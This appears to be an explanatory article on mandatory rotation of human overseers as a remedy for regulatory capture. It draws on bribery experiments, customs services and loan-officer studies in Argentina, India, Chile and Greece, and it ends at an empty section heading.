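# Mandatory rotation of overseers as a defense against capture

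## What capture is and how rotation is meant to prevent it

Mandatory rotation is a rule that ends an overseer's assignment to one party after a fixed time, whatever the quality of the work. Accounting rules impose it on company auditors, bank supervisors on their examiners, and foreign ministries on their diplomats. Ottoman rulers were already moving public officials around to limit corruption, according to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a literature review from the anti-corruption research center U4. Germany's interior ministry ordered in 1998 that federal employees in posts especially exposed to corruption move every five years, while civil servants in Singapore may stay for up to ten. Whether to rotate overseers is now also a question in artificial intelligence, where outside evaluators work inside the companies they assess and some people spend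 their working days with a single AI system.

Capture occurs when an overseer's judgment comes to serve the party overseen instead of those the overseer works for. The case for rotation assumes that the risk of capture grows with tenure, the time one overseer has spent assigned to the same party. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railroads. Olney predicted that the older the commission got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things." Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that it records only what one interested observer expected to happen.

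Their own strict test for regulatory capture requires that a regulator repeatedly favor the industry's interest over the public's, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. GAO's *FDIC Could Better Address Regulatory Capture Risks* (2020), a US congressional audit office study of bank supervision, also includes the industry's actions in its definition. The broader sense is more useful for rotation, because an overseer can gradually come to favor a party without anyone there trying to influence them.

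Capture also varies in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or with an entirely new policy and agency, and weak when outside influence reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common. Because weakly captured oversight still has benefits, a remedy that destroys it could do more harm than the capture did.

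### Four routes to capture

The crudest route to capture is an exchange of favors, in which the overseen party gives the overseer something of value and gets leniency in return. Besides bribes, GAO lists loans on better-than-market terms and future jobs.

Personal familiarity can lead to capture without any bargain between the overseer and the overseen. People care what those they meet regularly think of them, and they find it harder to write a damaging report about someone they like. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak 2014) supports this with a study of supermarket cashiers. A cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind, who could watch, but not when their shifts seldom overlapped. The effect seems to have come from the prospect of meeting again. Familiarity can also work through discomfort. GAO notes that bank executives can make disagreement so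 unpleasant that examiners soften their findings to avoid more of it.

An overseer may also sincerely adopt the other side's outlook. Kwak attributes this to group identity, since people trust those they see as their own kind, and to status, since they borrow opinions from those they look up to. In 2010 a team from a new consumer protection bureau visited a large financial institution, where an executive mistook a bank regulator's employee for a member of the team. The employee, whose agency typically stationed its staff on the premises, replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak thinks this kind of influence is harder to guard against than bribery, because an official who sides with a bank for gain would switch for a better offer, while one who believes in the bank's position would not. Kwak also concedes that in most cases nobody could prove that this influence decided the outcome. The evidence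 for it comes largely from experiments on people other than overseers, in other settings.

The last route to capture is dependence on the overseen party for information. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* sets out a model in which the firm has most of the knowledge about what different rules would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's own efforts. This route requires no friendship or favor, because even an honest overseer may be judging on evidence that the overseen party selected.

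A time limit affects some of these routes more than others. It reduces favors and familiarity most directly, because both usually need the same two people to keep meeting, but it affects only ties that the assignment created. Kwak gives the example of offshore oil platform inspectors in Louisiana, many of whom had worked for the oil companies and grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected. A transfer to the next platform would leave those friendships as they were. The effect on outlook is mixed. An examiner who has absorbed one bank's habits may shed them on leaving, but one who has come to believe that whatever is good for banks is good for the country will carry that belief to the next bank. Dependence on information is likely to get worse, because a newcomer has to ask the party to explain nearly everything, including which questions are worth asking.

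### How rotation could help

The most obvious benefit of rotation is that it ends relationships, including corrupt ones that nobody has detected. It also makes a favor to the current overseer worth less. U4 explains that a would-be briber cannot predict how a newcomer will react and risks being reported, and that whatever the bribe buys lasts only until the next rotation. But rotation can increase corruption under some conditions if a broker stays in place, according to a model by the economist Bayar that U4 summarizes. In the model, the broker pays once to befriend each new official and sells the connection to many clients. Faster rotation can discourage the broker.

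Rotation also has benefits unrelated to friendship or money. An overseer who accepted a doubtful practice in the first year has a reason to keep accepting it, because a later objection would expose the earlier mistake. A newcomer's "fresh look" can bring problems to light because the newcomer has no such record to defend and does not share the predecessor's assumptions.

The successor check affects the predecessor before the handover. An overseer who knows that a successor will soon see the same facts has reason to report a problem before the successor finds it. This pressure can last for the whole assignment, and it could do more good than the move itself. It fails if the successor gains by keeping quiet or cannot see what the predecessor saw, so record-keeping matters. GAO reports that examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, save their documentation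 in an online database open to reviewers elsewhere in the agency. A successor with the same access could check what the last examiner had known.

### What rotation costs

Party-specific knowledge is what an overseer knows about one party and cannot take to the next post or fully hand over, such as which manager exaggerates, which figures have an odd history, and what a normal month looks like. The *Close-Off Document* on long association, from IESBA, the body that writes the international ethics code for accountants, says in a single sentence that a long relationship may create a "familiarity threat" and that understanding the client is "fundamental to audit quality." In a draft of the rule, IESBA called the issues "complex and interwoven."

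The loss is greatest in the first year, when the newcomer is still learning. According to U4, the World Customs Organization advises agencies to plan for delays during that period. U4 also lists relocation and training among the costs of rotation. Police in Namibia thought well of their rotation policy but seldom applied it because they found it too expensive.

A known end date also gives an overseer less reason to learn. Six months spent mastering one company's systems is worthwhile in a ten-year posting but hardly in a two-year one. But the prospect of a move can also raise effort. In an experiment by Wei (2020) that U4 describes, people who knew they would rotate held back less of their output. People may hold back because they fear that good results will bring higher targets later, and rotation weakens that fear.

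Then there are the ties worth keeping. Reiss (2012), in *The Benefits of Capture*, argues that closeness between agency and industry can improve both information and compliance. The difficulty, as Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, see it, is that the conditions that foster cooperation often foster corruption as well. They treat regulation as a repeated game. Each year the firm can comply in good faith or evade, and the regulator can be flexible or enforce to the letter. Mutual cooperation lasts only if δ, the weight that each side puts on next year's payoff relative to this year's, is greater than both

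(T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

T is the payoff for exploiting a cooperative partner, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual hostility, and S for cooperating when the partner does not. The weight δ is the ordinary discount factor multiplied by the probability of another round.

Rotation lowers that probability for any given pair. With made-up payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two thresholds are 0.50 and 0.67. If a payoff next year is worth 95 percent of the same payoff this year and the overseer has a 90 percent chance of staying, δ is about 0.86 and cooperation holds. If the chance of staying is 50 percent, δ is about 0.48 and cooperation breaks down. A corrupt bargain depends on future dealings in much the same way, since neither side can enforce it in court. Rotation therefore undermines both honest and corrupt cooperation, and Ayres and Braithwaite would rather admit public interest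 groups to the process as a third party. They describe their argument as purely theoretical.

### Persons, firms and agencies

A rotation rule may replace a person, a whole firm or an agency. When only the partner in charge of a company's audit changes, the colleagues and files stay, so the audit firm keeps much of its knowledge of the client and any interest it has in pleasing that client. Replacing the firm removes that interest, along with the team and its experience. Rotation between agencies is rarer, though something close to it exists in the US, where state supervisors and the FDIC take turns examining some banks.

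Rotating staff does little about pressure on an agency as a whole. GAO notes that a bank can threaten to switch regulators by changing its charter, which would deprive some regulators of fees. That threat is just as strong whoever examines the bank. Olney's prediction was also about a commission growing old, and new commissioners might have inherited its habits.

Random assignment is a different tool from mandatory rotation, although people often call it rotation. It delays the choice of who will inspect a given shipment or site, which makes it hard to arrange anything in advance, even for people who have known each other for years. If the draw comes from a small local pool, it also sacrifices little knowledge. Mandatory rotation is predictable, but it limits how long the same people keep meeting, which random assignment does not. Customs authorities treat the two as separate measures. A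 2003 declaration by members of the World Customs Organization, quoted by U4, recommends both random allocation of examinations and rotation of assignments, but regular relocation only "in certain circumstances."

Bans on later employment target only one favor, the job offer, and don't limit tenure. GAO calls these bans cooling-off periods. In rotation rules, a cooling-off period is the time that must pass before a rotated overseer may return to the same party.

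### An invented example

How long an assignment should last depends on how the overseer's skill and willingness to report change over time. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate this. The example assumes that oversight quality in a given year is skill, the share of problems the overseer can spot, multiplied by willingness, the share of those problems the overseer then reports. It also assumes that skill rises quickly and then levels off, while willingness falls slowly at first and then faster.

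| Year | Skill | Willingness | Quality that year | Average over a term of this length | Average if willingness stays at 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

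The best term is five years, but only narrowly, with an average quality of 0.647 before rounding, against 0.645 for four years. Rotating in year three, when quality peaks, would be a mistake because the replacement starts at 0.49. The overseer should stay as long as quality in the coming year is expected to exceed the average so far, which is narrowly true for year five but not for year six. Terms one year shorter or longer than the best do almost as well, lowering the average by about 0.002 and 0.011 respectively. Very short terms do much worse, averaging 0.58 for two years and 0.49 for one.

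If willingness instead stays at 0.98 throughout, as in the last column, the average rises with every year added to the term, and each rotation brings a loss and no benefit. At the end of year six, rotation replaces an overseer working at 0.86 with one working at 0.49. At the opposite extreme, an overseer's skill is entirely general and stands at 0.80 from the first day. If willingness falls as before, the best term is a single year.

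The example leaves out some of the effects described above. A newcomer's fresh look would raise the first-year figure, and the prospect of a successor checking the work would slow the fall in willingness under a time limit. But a time limit would also weaken the reasons to learn, which would lower the average. If a known four-year limit left skill a tenth lower in every year, the four-year average would drop from 0.65 to 0.58, worse than a six-year term without that effect.

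### Why comparing tenures misleads

Comparing long-serving overseers with new ones can hide a fall in willingness, because bad relationships tend to end early. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 careful overseers each miss 10 percent of problems and 50 careless ones each miss 30 percent, for an average of 20 percent. Over five years, complaints and dismissals remove 40 of the careless ones and none of the careful ones. The remaining 60 miss about 13 percent on average, though none of them has improved. Even if tenure had made each of them laxer by five percentage points, they would miss only about 18 percent, and a simple comparison would still favor long tenure.

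The opposite distortion can occur when a party drives out strict overseers and keeps pliable ones, which makes long tenure look worse than it is. Managers also make tenure harder to interpret when they use transfers to punish or reward staff, because a short stay in one post may then reflect suspected misconduct or favor. U4 reports that some border agencies in the European Union relocated officers for petty corruption that did not justify dismissal, and the Turkish national police used transfers both to punish and to reward.

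Changes of overseer that a rule forces on a fixed date are better evidence, because the date does not depend on how the relationship was going. At the FDIC, the lead examiner of a large bank serves five years and must then stay away from that bank for at least 24 months. Since 2019, examiners have not been allowed to lead more than two examinations in a row at the same small bank. A researcher could compare banks whose lead examiner has just reached the limit with similar banks in the same year whose lead examiner has not.

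Such comparisons also have weaknesses. They include only overseers who stayed until the limit, so the results apply to replacing people like them. Everyone knows the rotation date in advance and may change their behavior before it arrives. The FDIC's 2019 rule also formalized a largely informal policy, so comparing the years before and after it would probably understate the effect of rotation. The successor check can influence every overseer under the rule in every year, so a study of the handover alone will mostly miss its effect.

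## Bribery experiments and the rotation of customs officers

The *Federal Government Directive concerning the Prevention of Corruption in the Federal Administration*, adopted in June 1998, required every German federal office to identify the posts most open to corruption. It made staff rotation "the aim" in those posts and in the chain of supervision above them, with each posting generally limited to a set term, but it did not specify the number of years. The directive that replaced it, the *Richtlinie der Bundesregierung zur Korruptionsprävention in der Bundesverwaltung* (2004), introduced the five-year limit, which U4 dates to 1998.

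Offices may still keep someone longer if they record the reasons, and they often keep people longer. In *Integrität in der Bundesverwaltung* (2021), the interior ministry counted 13,122 people in high-risk posts at the top federal authorities in 2020, of whom 1,070 had stayed more than five years. In subordinate agencies, about a quarter of the 54,442 people in such posts had stayed that long. Specialization is one reason. According to the OECD, the federal procurement office aims to move staff after five to eight years, but many of its officials are too specialized to work in another unit, so the office supervises them more closely.

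The 1998 policy prompted the economist Klaus Abbink to test whether rotation reduces bribery enough to justify its cost. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) explains that field data could hardly answer this question, because nobody can measure bribery reliably before and after a reform, and reforms tend to follow scandals, which make people more careful anyway. Abbink therefore ran a laboratory experiment at the University of Bonn, later published as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy* (2004).

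### Abbink's game

Two players, a firm and an official, meet in each round. They earn talers, an invented currency that Abbink exchanged for cash at the end. A round has four steps:

1. The firm decides whether to offer the official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers. Making an offer costs the firm 2 talers, even if the official refuses.
2. The official accepts or refuses. An accepted bribe is worth three times as much to the official as it costs the firm.
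3. If the official accepts, the computer runs a lottery. With a probability of 0.3 percent, both players drop out and lose everything they have earned.
4. The official makes either an honest decision or a harmful one. The honest decision pays each of them 36 talers. The harmful one pays the firm 56 and the official 30, and it takes 3 talers from each of the 16 other people in the session.

The damage to the others, 48 talers in all, was always greater than what the pair could gain. The instructions never mentioned bribery, only transfers and a choice between X and Y. The small risk of detection added up over the rounds, so a pair that exchanged a bribe in all 30 had about a 9 percent chance of losing everything.

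Suppose the firm offers 6 talers and the official accepts. If the official then makes the harmful decision, each ends the round with 48 talers, compared with 36 when there is no bribe and the official decides honestly. But the official can take the bribe and still decide honestly, which leaves the official with 54 and the firm with 28. The firm cannot enforce the deal, so if the two meet only once, a selfish official cheats, and a firm that expects this offers nothing.

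When the same firm and official keep meeting, cheating brings the official 6 extra talers once, but if the firm then stops paying, the official loses 12 talers in every later round in which they would have traded favors. When the computer re-matches the players, the firm cannot punish the official who cheated, and an official who delivers cannot expect a reward from the same firm. In theory, perfectly selfish and far-sighted players who know which round is the last would never bribe under either arrangement. Even in a fixed pair, the official has no reason to deliver in round 30, so the firm has no reason to pay, which removes the reason to deliver in round 29, and so on back to the start. Experiments are needed to measure how much real people bribe.

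Abbink compared two groups of players, most of them students. In the first, 18 pairs, each made up of a firm and an official, stayed together for all 30 rounds. In the second, 54 people were paired at random every round and could not tell whom they were facing. Without telling the players, Abbink had divided the second group into nine pools of three firms and three officials, so a firm met each official in its pool in about one round out of three.

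| | Fixed pairs | Re-matched every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered per round, in talers (zero if none) | 2.93 | 1.65 |
| Rounds that ended in a harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Average rise in the firm's next offer after a harmful decision, compared with an honest one, in talers | 3.43 | 1.20 |
| Average payoff per person and round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 |

With rotation, bribes fell by almost half and harmful decisions by two thirds. Both differences were statistically significant. Harmful decisions fell further than bribes because officials who had been offered a bribe were also less likely to make a harmful decision in return. They refused bribes about as often as before, so rotation didn't make them more reluctant to take money.

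Abbink didn't assign people to the two arrangements at random, which weakens the comparison. The fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment that Abbink had run with two colleagues, although it used the same software and its instructions differed only in the paragraph on matching. The evidence on officials is also weaker than the headline figures suggest. When Abbink compared responses to small and large bribes separately, the difference between the arrangements was no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level.

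Some bribery continued even when the two sides had no prospect of meeting again. Abbink points to the bribery of International Olympic Committee members over the choice of host cities, where the two sides had no further dealings after the vote. Some people return a favor simply because they received one, and rotation does little to prevent this.

### Other players and other rules

Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, ran bribery experiments with Chinese and German subjects. In both countries, officials who had taken a bribe were less likely to grant the favor when the briber was a stranger. German firms seem to have expected this, since they offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes. Among Chinese firms the drop was not significant. U4 reports that Bühren links this to *guanxi*, a Chinese norm of strong reciprocal ties, which may lead a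 briber to expect a return even from a stranger. That explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because finding a significant drop in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

Cheating by officials is therefore central to how rotation works in these games. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, removed that possibility by studying officials who had committed themselves to returning the favor for any bribe they accepted. Rotation then had no effect on the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Firms kept offering bribes even though officials rarely accepted them. Fisar and colleagues consider this consistent with a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people usually choose what pays best but sometimes make mistakes, and make a mistake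 less often the more they would lose by it.

The result suggests that rotation can help even when corrupt officials reliably do what they are bribed to do, as many do, for instance because they belong to a network that depends on its reputation. A count of attempted bribes would be a poor measure of success, since attempts held steady while corruption fell.

Corruption often needs more than two people. *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors* (Shen, Betz and colleagues, 2020) added a third player to represent emissions trading, where a firm reports its pollution, a private verifier confirms the report and an official may check it. Firms reported more truthfully when both the verifier and the official rotated. Rotating only one of them did not have this effect, and no form of rotation significantly changed how officials behaved. *Can staff-rotation of verifiers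 and local regulators improve truthful reporting* (Shen, Betz and Ortmann, 2014), which gave early results from the same experiment with 198 participants, had found that rotating only the officials did reduce successful under-reporting. The published analysis is less favorable to partial rotation, though the groups that tested it were also slightly smaller.

One experiment contradicts Abbink. *Staff Rotation as the Anti-corruption Tool* (2014) modified the game to test whether the time between rotations matters. It found that the interval made no difference and that bribery was less common with no rotation at all. U4 doesn't mention this experiment when it reports that later studies broadly agree with Abbink. The changes to the game may explain the reversal, but the effect of rotation is evidently more fragile than Abbink's figures alone suggest.

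### What the laboratory leaves out

Abbink's game could show a benefit of rotation but almost none of its drawbacks. Players have no skill to lose, because choosing between X and Y takes no knowledge of the firm. An official in the first round with a new partner is therefore as competent as one in the thirtieth with an old one. Abbink states that the data do not cover lost familiarity, training or the higher salaries that more versatile staff might command.

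The experiment also leaves out friendship. Curtains separated the players, who never learned whom they were dealing with, even in fixed pairs. The experiment may understate what rotation can do, because it could not show any effect on favors between friends.

Abbink's players learned nothing about what happened in other pairs, which biases the result the other way, toward overstating the effect of rotation. In a real office, a colleague who stays behind can tell traders that the newcomer will take bribes and how much to offer, and tell the newcomer which traders pay. A single conversation might restore much of the predictability that the old pair took months to build.

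The experiment differs most from mandatory rotation in how long a firm and an official deal with each other. Changing partners every round is closer to random assignment, and Abbink concedes that no administration could give a firm a new official for each dealing. Under the German rule that prompted the experiment, a firm that deals with the same official once a month would meet that official 60 times in five years. Abbink's fixed pairs, among whom bribery flourished, met only 30 times. By that measure, the German rule resembles the fixed pairing.

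### Evidence from customs services

Customs services offer a rough test outside the laboratory. They have many offices to rotate staff between, and a trader may gain a great deal from one lenient officer. In 2016, 13 of 20 countries told a G20 working group that they rotated customs staff. U4 also cites a study of border agencies in the European Union, where five years was the most common term. Estonia and Lithuania required only senior officers to rotate, while Poland and Bulgaria exempted them.

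Few researchers have measured the effects of staff rotation. A 2017 literature review that U4 cites found no quantitative or ethnographic studies of whether it works. The evidence U4 could collect is mostly case reports and opinions.

The most striking success comes from Moldova, where the customs administration moved 168 people in the second half of 2002. It moved 80 percent of the staff at its office in the city of Cahul and later reported that the office had collected more revenue in one week than in the whole previous month. The jump suggests that the old staff had been letting a great deal through. But one week after a mass transfer, staff are on guard and have not had time to form new ties, so the figure is weak evidence of how a routine schedule would work after five years. In a survey of 107 people working in customs in Kenya, about 70 percent agreed that rotation had improved revenue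 collection and 11 percent disagreed, but the survey measured opinion rather than revenue.

Rotation fared worse in Serbia in the 1990s. Begovic and Mijatovic, whose study U4 summarizes, found that it failed because corrupt networks quickly adapted to new border crossings. In Shenzhen, China, several rounds of rotation did not stop bribery in one customs division, which, according to a press report, had copied the practices of other divisions. In both places the corrupt relationship involved more people than the pair that rotation separated, so an officer who moved to another crossing could find the same network there. Similarly, in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, moving one of the people who had to collude achieved little while the other stayed.

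Rotation might even spread corruption. U4 cites della Porta and Vannucci's theory that officials who know how to build corrupt networks carry that knowledge to each new post. This would do the most harm where corruption is confined to a few offices, because rotation would expose honest offices to experienced bribe-takers. The risk is plausible but unproven, since U4 gives no case in which anyone traced the spread of corruption to transferred staff.

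Rotating customs officers also has drawbacks that the laboratory experiments did not include. In El Salvador, poor planning left rotated staff without the access they needed to do their jobs, which reportedly caused widespread delays. Countries with few qualified auditors and accountants may have nobody suitable to send as a replacement. Begovic and Mijatovic consider rotation generally effective against corruption despite the failures in Serbia, but because of its drawbacks they would use it first where corruption is high.

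### When managers misuse rotation

In Abbink's experiment, a computer matched players at random. In a real service, someone assigns the posts and can sell them. Customs officers in Benin paid bribes to get lucrative posts, then took bribes once there, partly to recover what they had paid. Faster rotation pushes such officers to extort more unless the price of a post falls along with the term, because they have less time to recover their money. A hypothetical officer who pays 6,000 euros for a post must collect 250 euros a month to break even in two years, but only 100 a month to break even in five.

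Managers can also use transfers against honest staff. U4 cites a warning by Langseth and colleagues that corrupt superiors may use rotation to punish subordinates who resist corruption. In a study of the Turkish national police, most respondents thought their superiors often applied rotation unfairly. One admitted to getting a false medical report to avoid a transfer he saw as a politically motivated demotion. Romania repealed mandatory rotation for sensitive public posts in 2016, partly because people associated it with punishment under communism. Rotation weakens oversight if officers expect a transfer after reporting a powerful trader or a superior.

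The World Customs Organization advises that rotation be transparent, free of favoritism and a clearly understood condition of service. A fixed term that applies to everyone leaves managers little discretion over when an officer moves. The choice of destination is harder to protect. In Mexico, a secretary in the customs administration sold a secret rotation schedule to organized criminals, who could then see where each officer would work. If an administration published the length of each term but drew destinations by lot shortly before the move, staff would have less information to sell, although a lottery may send an officer to a post that requires skills the officer lacks.

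## Loan officers at a bank with a three-year limit

The officials in Abbink's experiment had no successors who could expose them, and customs services have rarely measured the effects of rotation. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini measured them at a large multinational bank in Argentina in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2008), published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The bank's loan officers recorded their judgments every month, and later defaults showed how accurate those judgments were. The study is strong evidence that checks by successors can work.

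### Why an officer hides bad news

Each company that borrowed from the bank's small and medium business division had one loan officer, and a typical officer looked after ten companies. The officer recommended how much to lend, stayed in regular contact with the company, and gave it a monthly risk rating from 1 (safest) to 5. Companies in default or foreclosure had to get a 4 or 5, so the officer's discretion lay in choosing among 1, 2 and 3. On average the ratings were informative. Ten percent of companies rated 1 defaulted within a year, compared with 37 percent of those rated 2 and 49 percent of those rated 3.

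Loan officers both lend to companies and rate them, and the two jobs conflict. An officer who downgrades a company after two years of lending to it casts doubt on their own earlier recommendations. Bonuses did not offset this, because they grew with the revenue from an officer's companies and did not depend on the accuracy of the ratings. An officer who gives a flattering rating is protecting themselves rather than being loyal to the borrower, but the borrower still benefits.

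Hertzberg and colleagues model an officer whom the bank judges on two abilities, making good loans and spotting bad ones. In an invented example, the bank initially thinks an officer is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong officer's loans turn out well 70 percent of the time and a weak officer's 30 percent. When a loan is going bad, a strong officer notices 65 percent of the time and a weak one 35 percent. Reporting a bad loan suggests vigilance but also poor lending, and the lending counts for more, so the bank's estimate that the officer is strong falls from 50 to 44 percent. If nobody else will ever look at the loan, the officer does better to say nothing. The bank expects every officer to hide bad news, so it learns nothing from silence and leaves its estimate at 50 percent.

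Rotation adds a successor who has an even chance of noticing the problem and, not having made the loan, no reason to hide it. If the successor reports what the officer did not, the officer seems to have failed at both tasks, and the estimate drops to 19 percent. If the successor misses it too, the estimate rises to 59 percent. Staying silent now gives the officer an average estimate of 39 percent, which is worse than the 44 percent from confessing. The full model also allows the company to recover by luck, which gives the officer a reason to wait and confess only when the handover is near.

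### How the rule separates the officer from the borrower

The bank's internal policy recommended that no loan officer keep a company for more than three years. During the first two and a half years, the chance that a pairing of officer and company would end in any given month was below 5 percent. Of the pairings that reached month 34, 58 percent ended within the next three months. Most changes of officer are of little use for studying rotation, because the bank often passed a defaulting company to a specialist in bad debts. In those cases the company's decline caused the change.

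The timing of this jump depended only on when the officer had started working with the company. Officers took on companies at different times, so the same officer could be close to the limit with one company and far from it with another.

The data cover 1,248 companies and 100 officers, with the main analysis running from December 1997 to December 2001. The typical company borrowed from seven banks, and Argentina's central bank collected each bank's rating of it, so Hertzberg and colleagues could compare an officer's rating with the ratings other banks gave the same company in the same month. This comparison removes the effect of any change in the company that all its lenders could see. They also examined a second rating, which a computer calculated from financial statements, collateral and repayment history without using the officer's opinion. That rating's power to predict default showed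 no pattern around the three-year limit.

### What changed in the third year

At the end of its first year with a loan officer, a company rated 2 was 20 percentage points more likely to default within twelve months than one rated 1, after accounting for other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year the difference had disappeared, so the officer's choice between a 1 and a 2 added no information to other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year the difference was 28 points.

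Officers had also grown too optimistic during the first two years. They reversed this in the year before the limit, raising their risk ratings by an average of 12 percent of a standard deviation. The shift was small, but the companies they downgraded were more likely to default.

The officers' ratings improved before any successor arrived, so a newcomer's fresh look cannot explain the improvement. Neither can gradual learning, because the ratings got worse in the second year before they got better. The improvement also appeared in pairings that continued past the limit, where the officer had faced the threat of rotation but kept the company. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could rotate officers at random, which would preserve the threat while moving fewer of them.

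They also argue that better ratings improved lending. They estimate that the bank's lending to these companies grew by 41 percent relative to lending by other banks between five and two quarters before the limit. The timing makes this argument less convincing, because most of the growth had occurred by three quarters before the limit, when the ratings still predicted very little, and the estimates fall as the ratings improve. The evidence that rotation changed what officers reported is much stronger than the evidence that it improved lending.

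The results apply to pairings that lasted almost three years at one bank. They cannot show how officers would have behaved with no limit or a shorter one. Even with the limit, the bank received poor ratings for much of the second year.

### Why confession costs less than exposure

To measure how downgrades affected officers' careers, Hertzberg and colleagues tracked the number of companies the bank assigned to each officer, which they took as a sign of the bank's confidence. An officer's portfolio later shrank by roughly 15 percent if the officer downgraded a company in the six months before the limit, and by roughly 30 percent if a successor downgraded the company soon after it. The second reduction was between about two and four and a half times as large as the first, depending on the measure of portfolio size and the other factors included in the analysis.

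Officers seem to have understood this. Downgrades were ten times as common in the six months before the limit as in the six months after it. A departing audit partner may similarly clean up a client's accounts before handing them over. The drop in downgrades after the limit also suggests that new officers were not inventing problems to make their predecessors look bad.

The oldest quarter of officers, those over 38, did not change their ratings as the limit approached, and being exposed by a successor did not significantly harm their careers. Their reputations were probably too well established for one bad loan to damage them.

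### Conditions for a successor check

The check depends first on a successor who can see the truth and prove it to others. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, studied a bank in India that also moved its officers after about three years, but where successors mostly could not do this. The officers made one-year loans to small farmers, who kept no accounts, paid no income tax and repaid everything in a single installment. An officer had to judge a farmer's honesty, plans and family support, and a successor had almost no way to check how carefully the officer had done so.

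Rotation made lending at this bank worse. Among 29,353 loans from officers who served their full term, those made in the last six months of the expected term were 10 percentage points more likely to default than earlier ones. For loans made in the last month, the difference was 22 points. Default was common, with 63 percent of all loans in the study not fully repaid by the due date.

Bhowal and colleagues tested whether clumsy handovers caused these extra defaults by looking at loans that should have passed to a successor but stayed with the same officer because the transfer came late. These loans also defaulted more often, by 15 points. The most likely explanation is that officers chose borrowers less carefully when they expected someone else to collect the debt. Yet as their terms ran out, the same officers became less willing to lend to people with a past default, which was the one fact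 about a borrower that a successor could look up.

A successor must also have no reason to protect the predecessor. In Argentina, newcomers could report bad news in their first six months without measurable harm to their careers, but a downgrade late in an assignment hurt them. They therefore had good reason to report inherited problems early, before the bank held them responsible. The check would be weaker if the newcomer were the predecessor's friend or expected to work under them later.

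Finally, someone with power over the predecessor's career has to compare the two reports and draw the right conclusion. The Argentine bank could do this because both officers rated the same company within a few months of each other. It could also act on what it learned, since all but one of the officers still worked there at the end of the seven-year study. Managers at the Indian bank could not tell whether a default was the fault of the officer who chose the borrower or the one who failed to follow up. Defaults were also more common the longer a newcomer had been in charge of an inherited loan, which Bhowal and colleagues saw as a sign that incoming officers, too, made less effort.

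### What borrowers and lenders lose

Rotation breaks up a working relationship even when it improves reporting. Drexler and Schoar (2014), in *Do Relationships Matter?*, measured the damage at BancoEstado, the largest lender to small businesses in Chile, using monthly records of 187,000 borrowers from 2006 to 2008. They compared what happened to clients when their loan officer fell seriously ill, took maternity leave, lost the job or resigned. In a normal month, about 6 percent of clits got a new loan, and about 4 percent of those up to date on their payments missed one. The table shows how these figures changed, in percentage points, while the officer was away or after the officer left.

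| Reason for absence | Officers | Clients getting a new loan | Clients missing a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick leave | 32 | −1.19 | +0.95 |
| Maternity leave | 33 | −1.03 | +0.76 |
| Dismissal | 26 | −1.77 | +0.92 |
| Resignation | 15 | −0.67 | +1.16 |

Across all four groups, new loans fell by about a fifth and missed payments rose by about a fifth. Clients applied for fewer loans, and replacements approved a smaller share of applications. When an officer fell ill, clients became more likely to borrow from another bank, which suggests that many of them were still creditworthy. The drop in new loans was largest for small borrowers and those with low credit scores, for whom a replacement had the least information on file.

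Losing a loan officer can hurt a borrower without hurting the bank, because the officer may have been too lenient. This seems to have been true of some clients whose officers were dismissed, since the replacements cut lending to people already in default. Replacements for officers on sick or maternity leave made no such cut, so most of the relationships that ended were probably useful to the bank.

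Drexler and Schoar conclude that turnover does less harm when the departing officer has both time and reason to brief a successor. They point to resignations, after which new loans fell least. Officers who resigned had usually given a few weeks' notice and wanted to protect their reputations in a small industry. But with only 15 resignations, the difference from sick leave could easily be due to chance, and missed payments rose at least as much as in the other groups. Mandatory rotation allows plenty of time for a handover, so it should do less harm than a sudden illness, though the results for maternity leave suggest that notice alone doesn't prevent the loss.

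Changing loan officers can hurt borrowers even when the bank keeps good files. In the mid-2010s a large Greek bank closed some of its units and moved their corporate borrowers, along with their files, to new loan officers elsewhere in the bank. Papoutsi (2021), in *Nothing compares to your loan officer*, found that 49 percent of these companies later renegotiated a loan, compared with 59 percent of those that kept their officer. The reassigned companies that did renegotiate had to put up more collateral and repay sooner. The effect was stronger for companies with good repayment records. It should have been weaker for them if the new officers were ending "evergreening," the practice of rolling over a failing company's loans to avoid admitting a loss.

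Reassignment can also affect borrowers who keep their officer. *Loan Officer Specialization and Credit Defaults* (2024) reports that when officers became less specialized by industry, default rates rose even among borrowers whom the bank had not reassigned. A bank could limit this effect by passing each company to another officer who knows its industry. The Argentine bank did not assign companies by industry, so it probably had less industry expertise to lose.

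## Inspectors of restaurants, factories and nuclear plants

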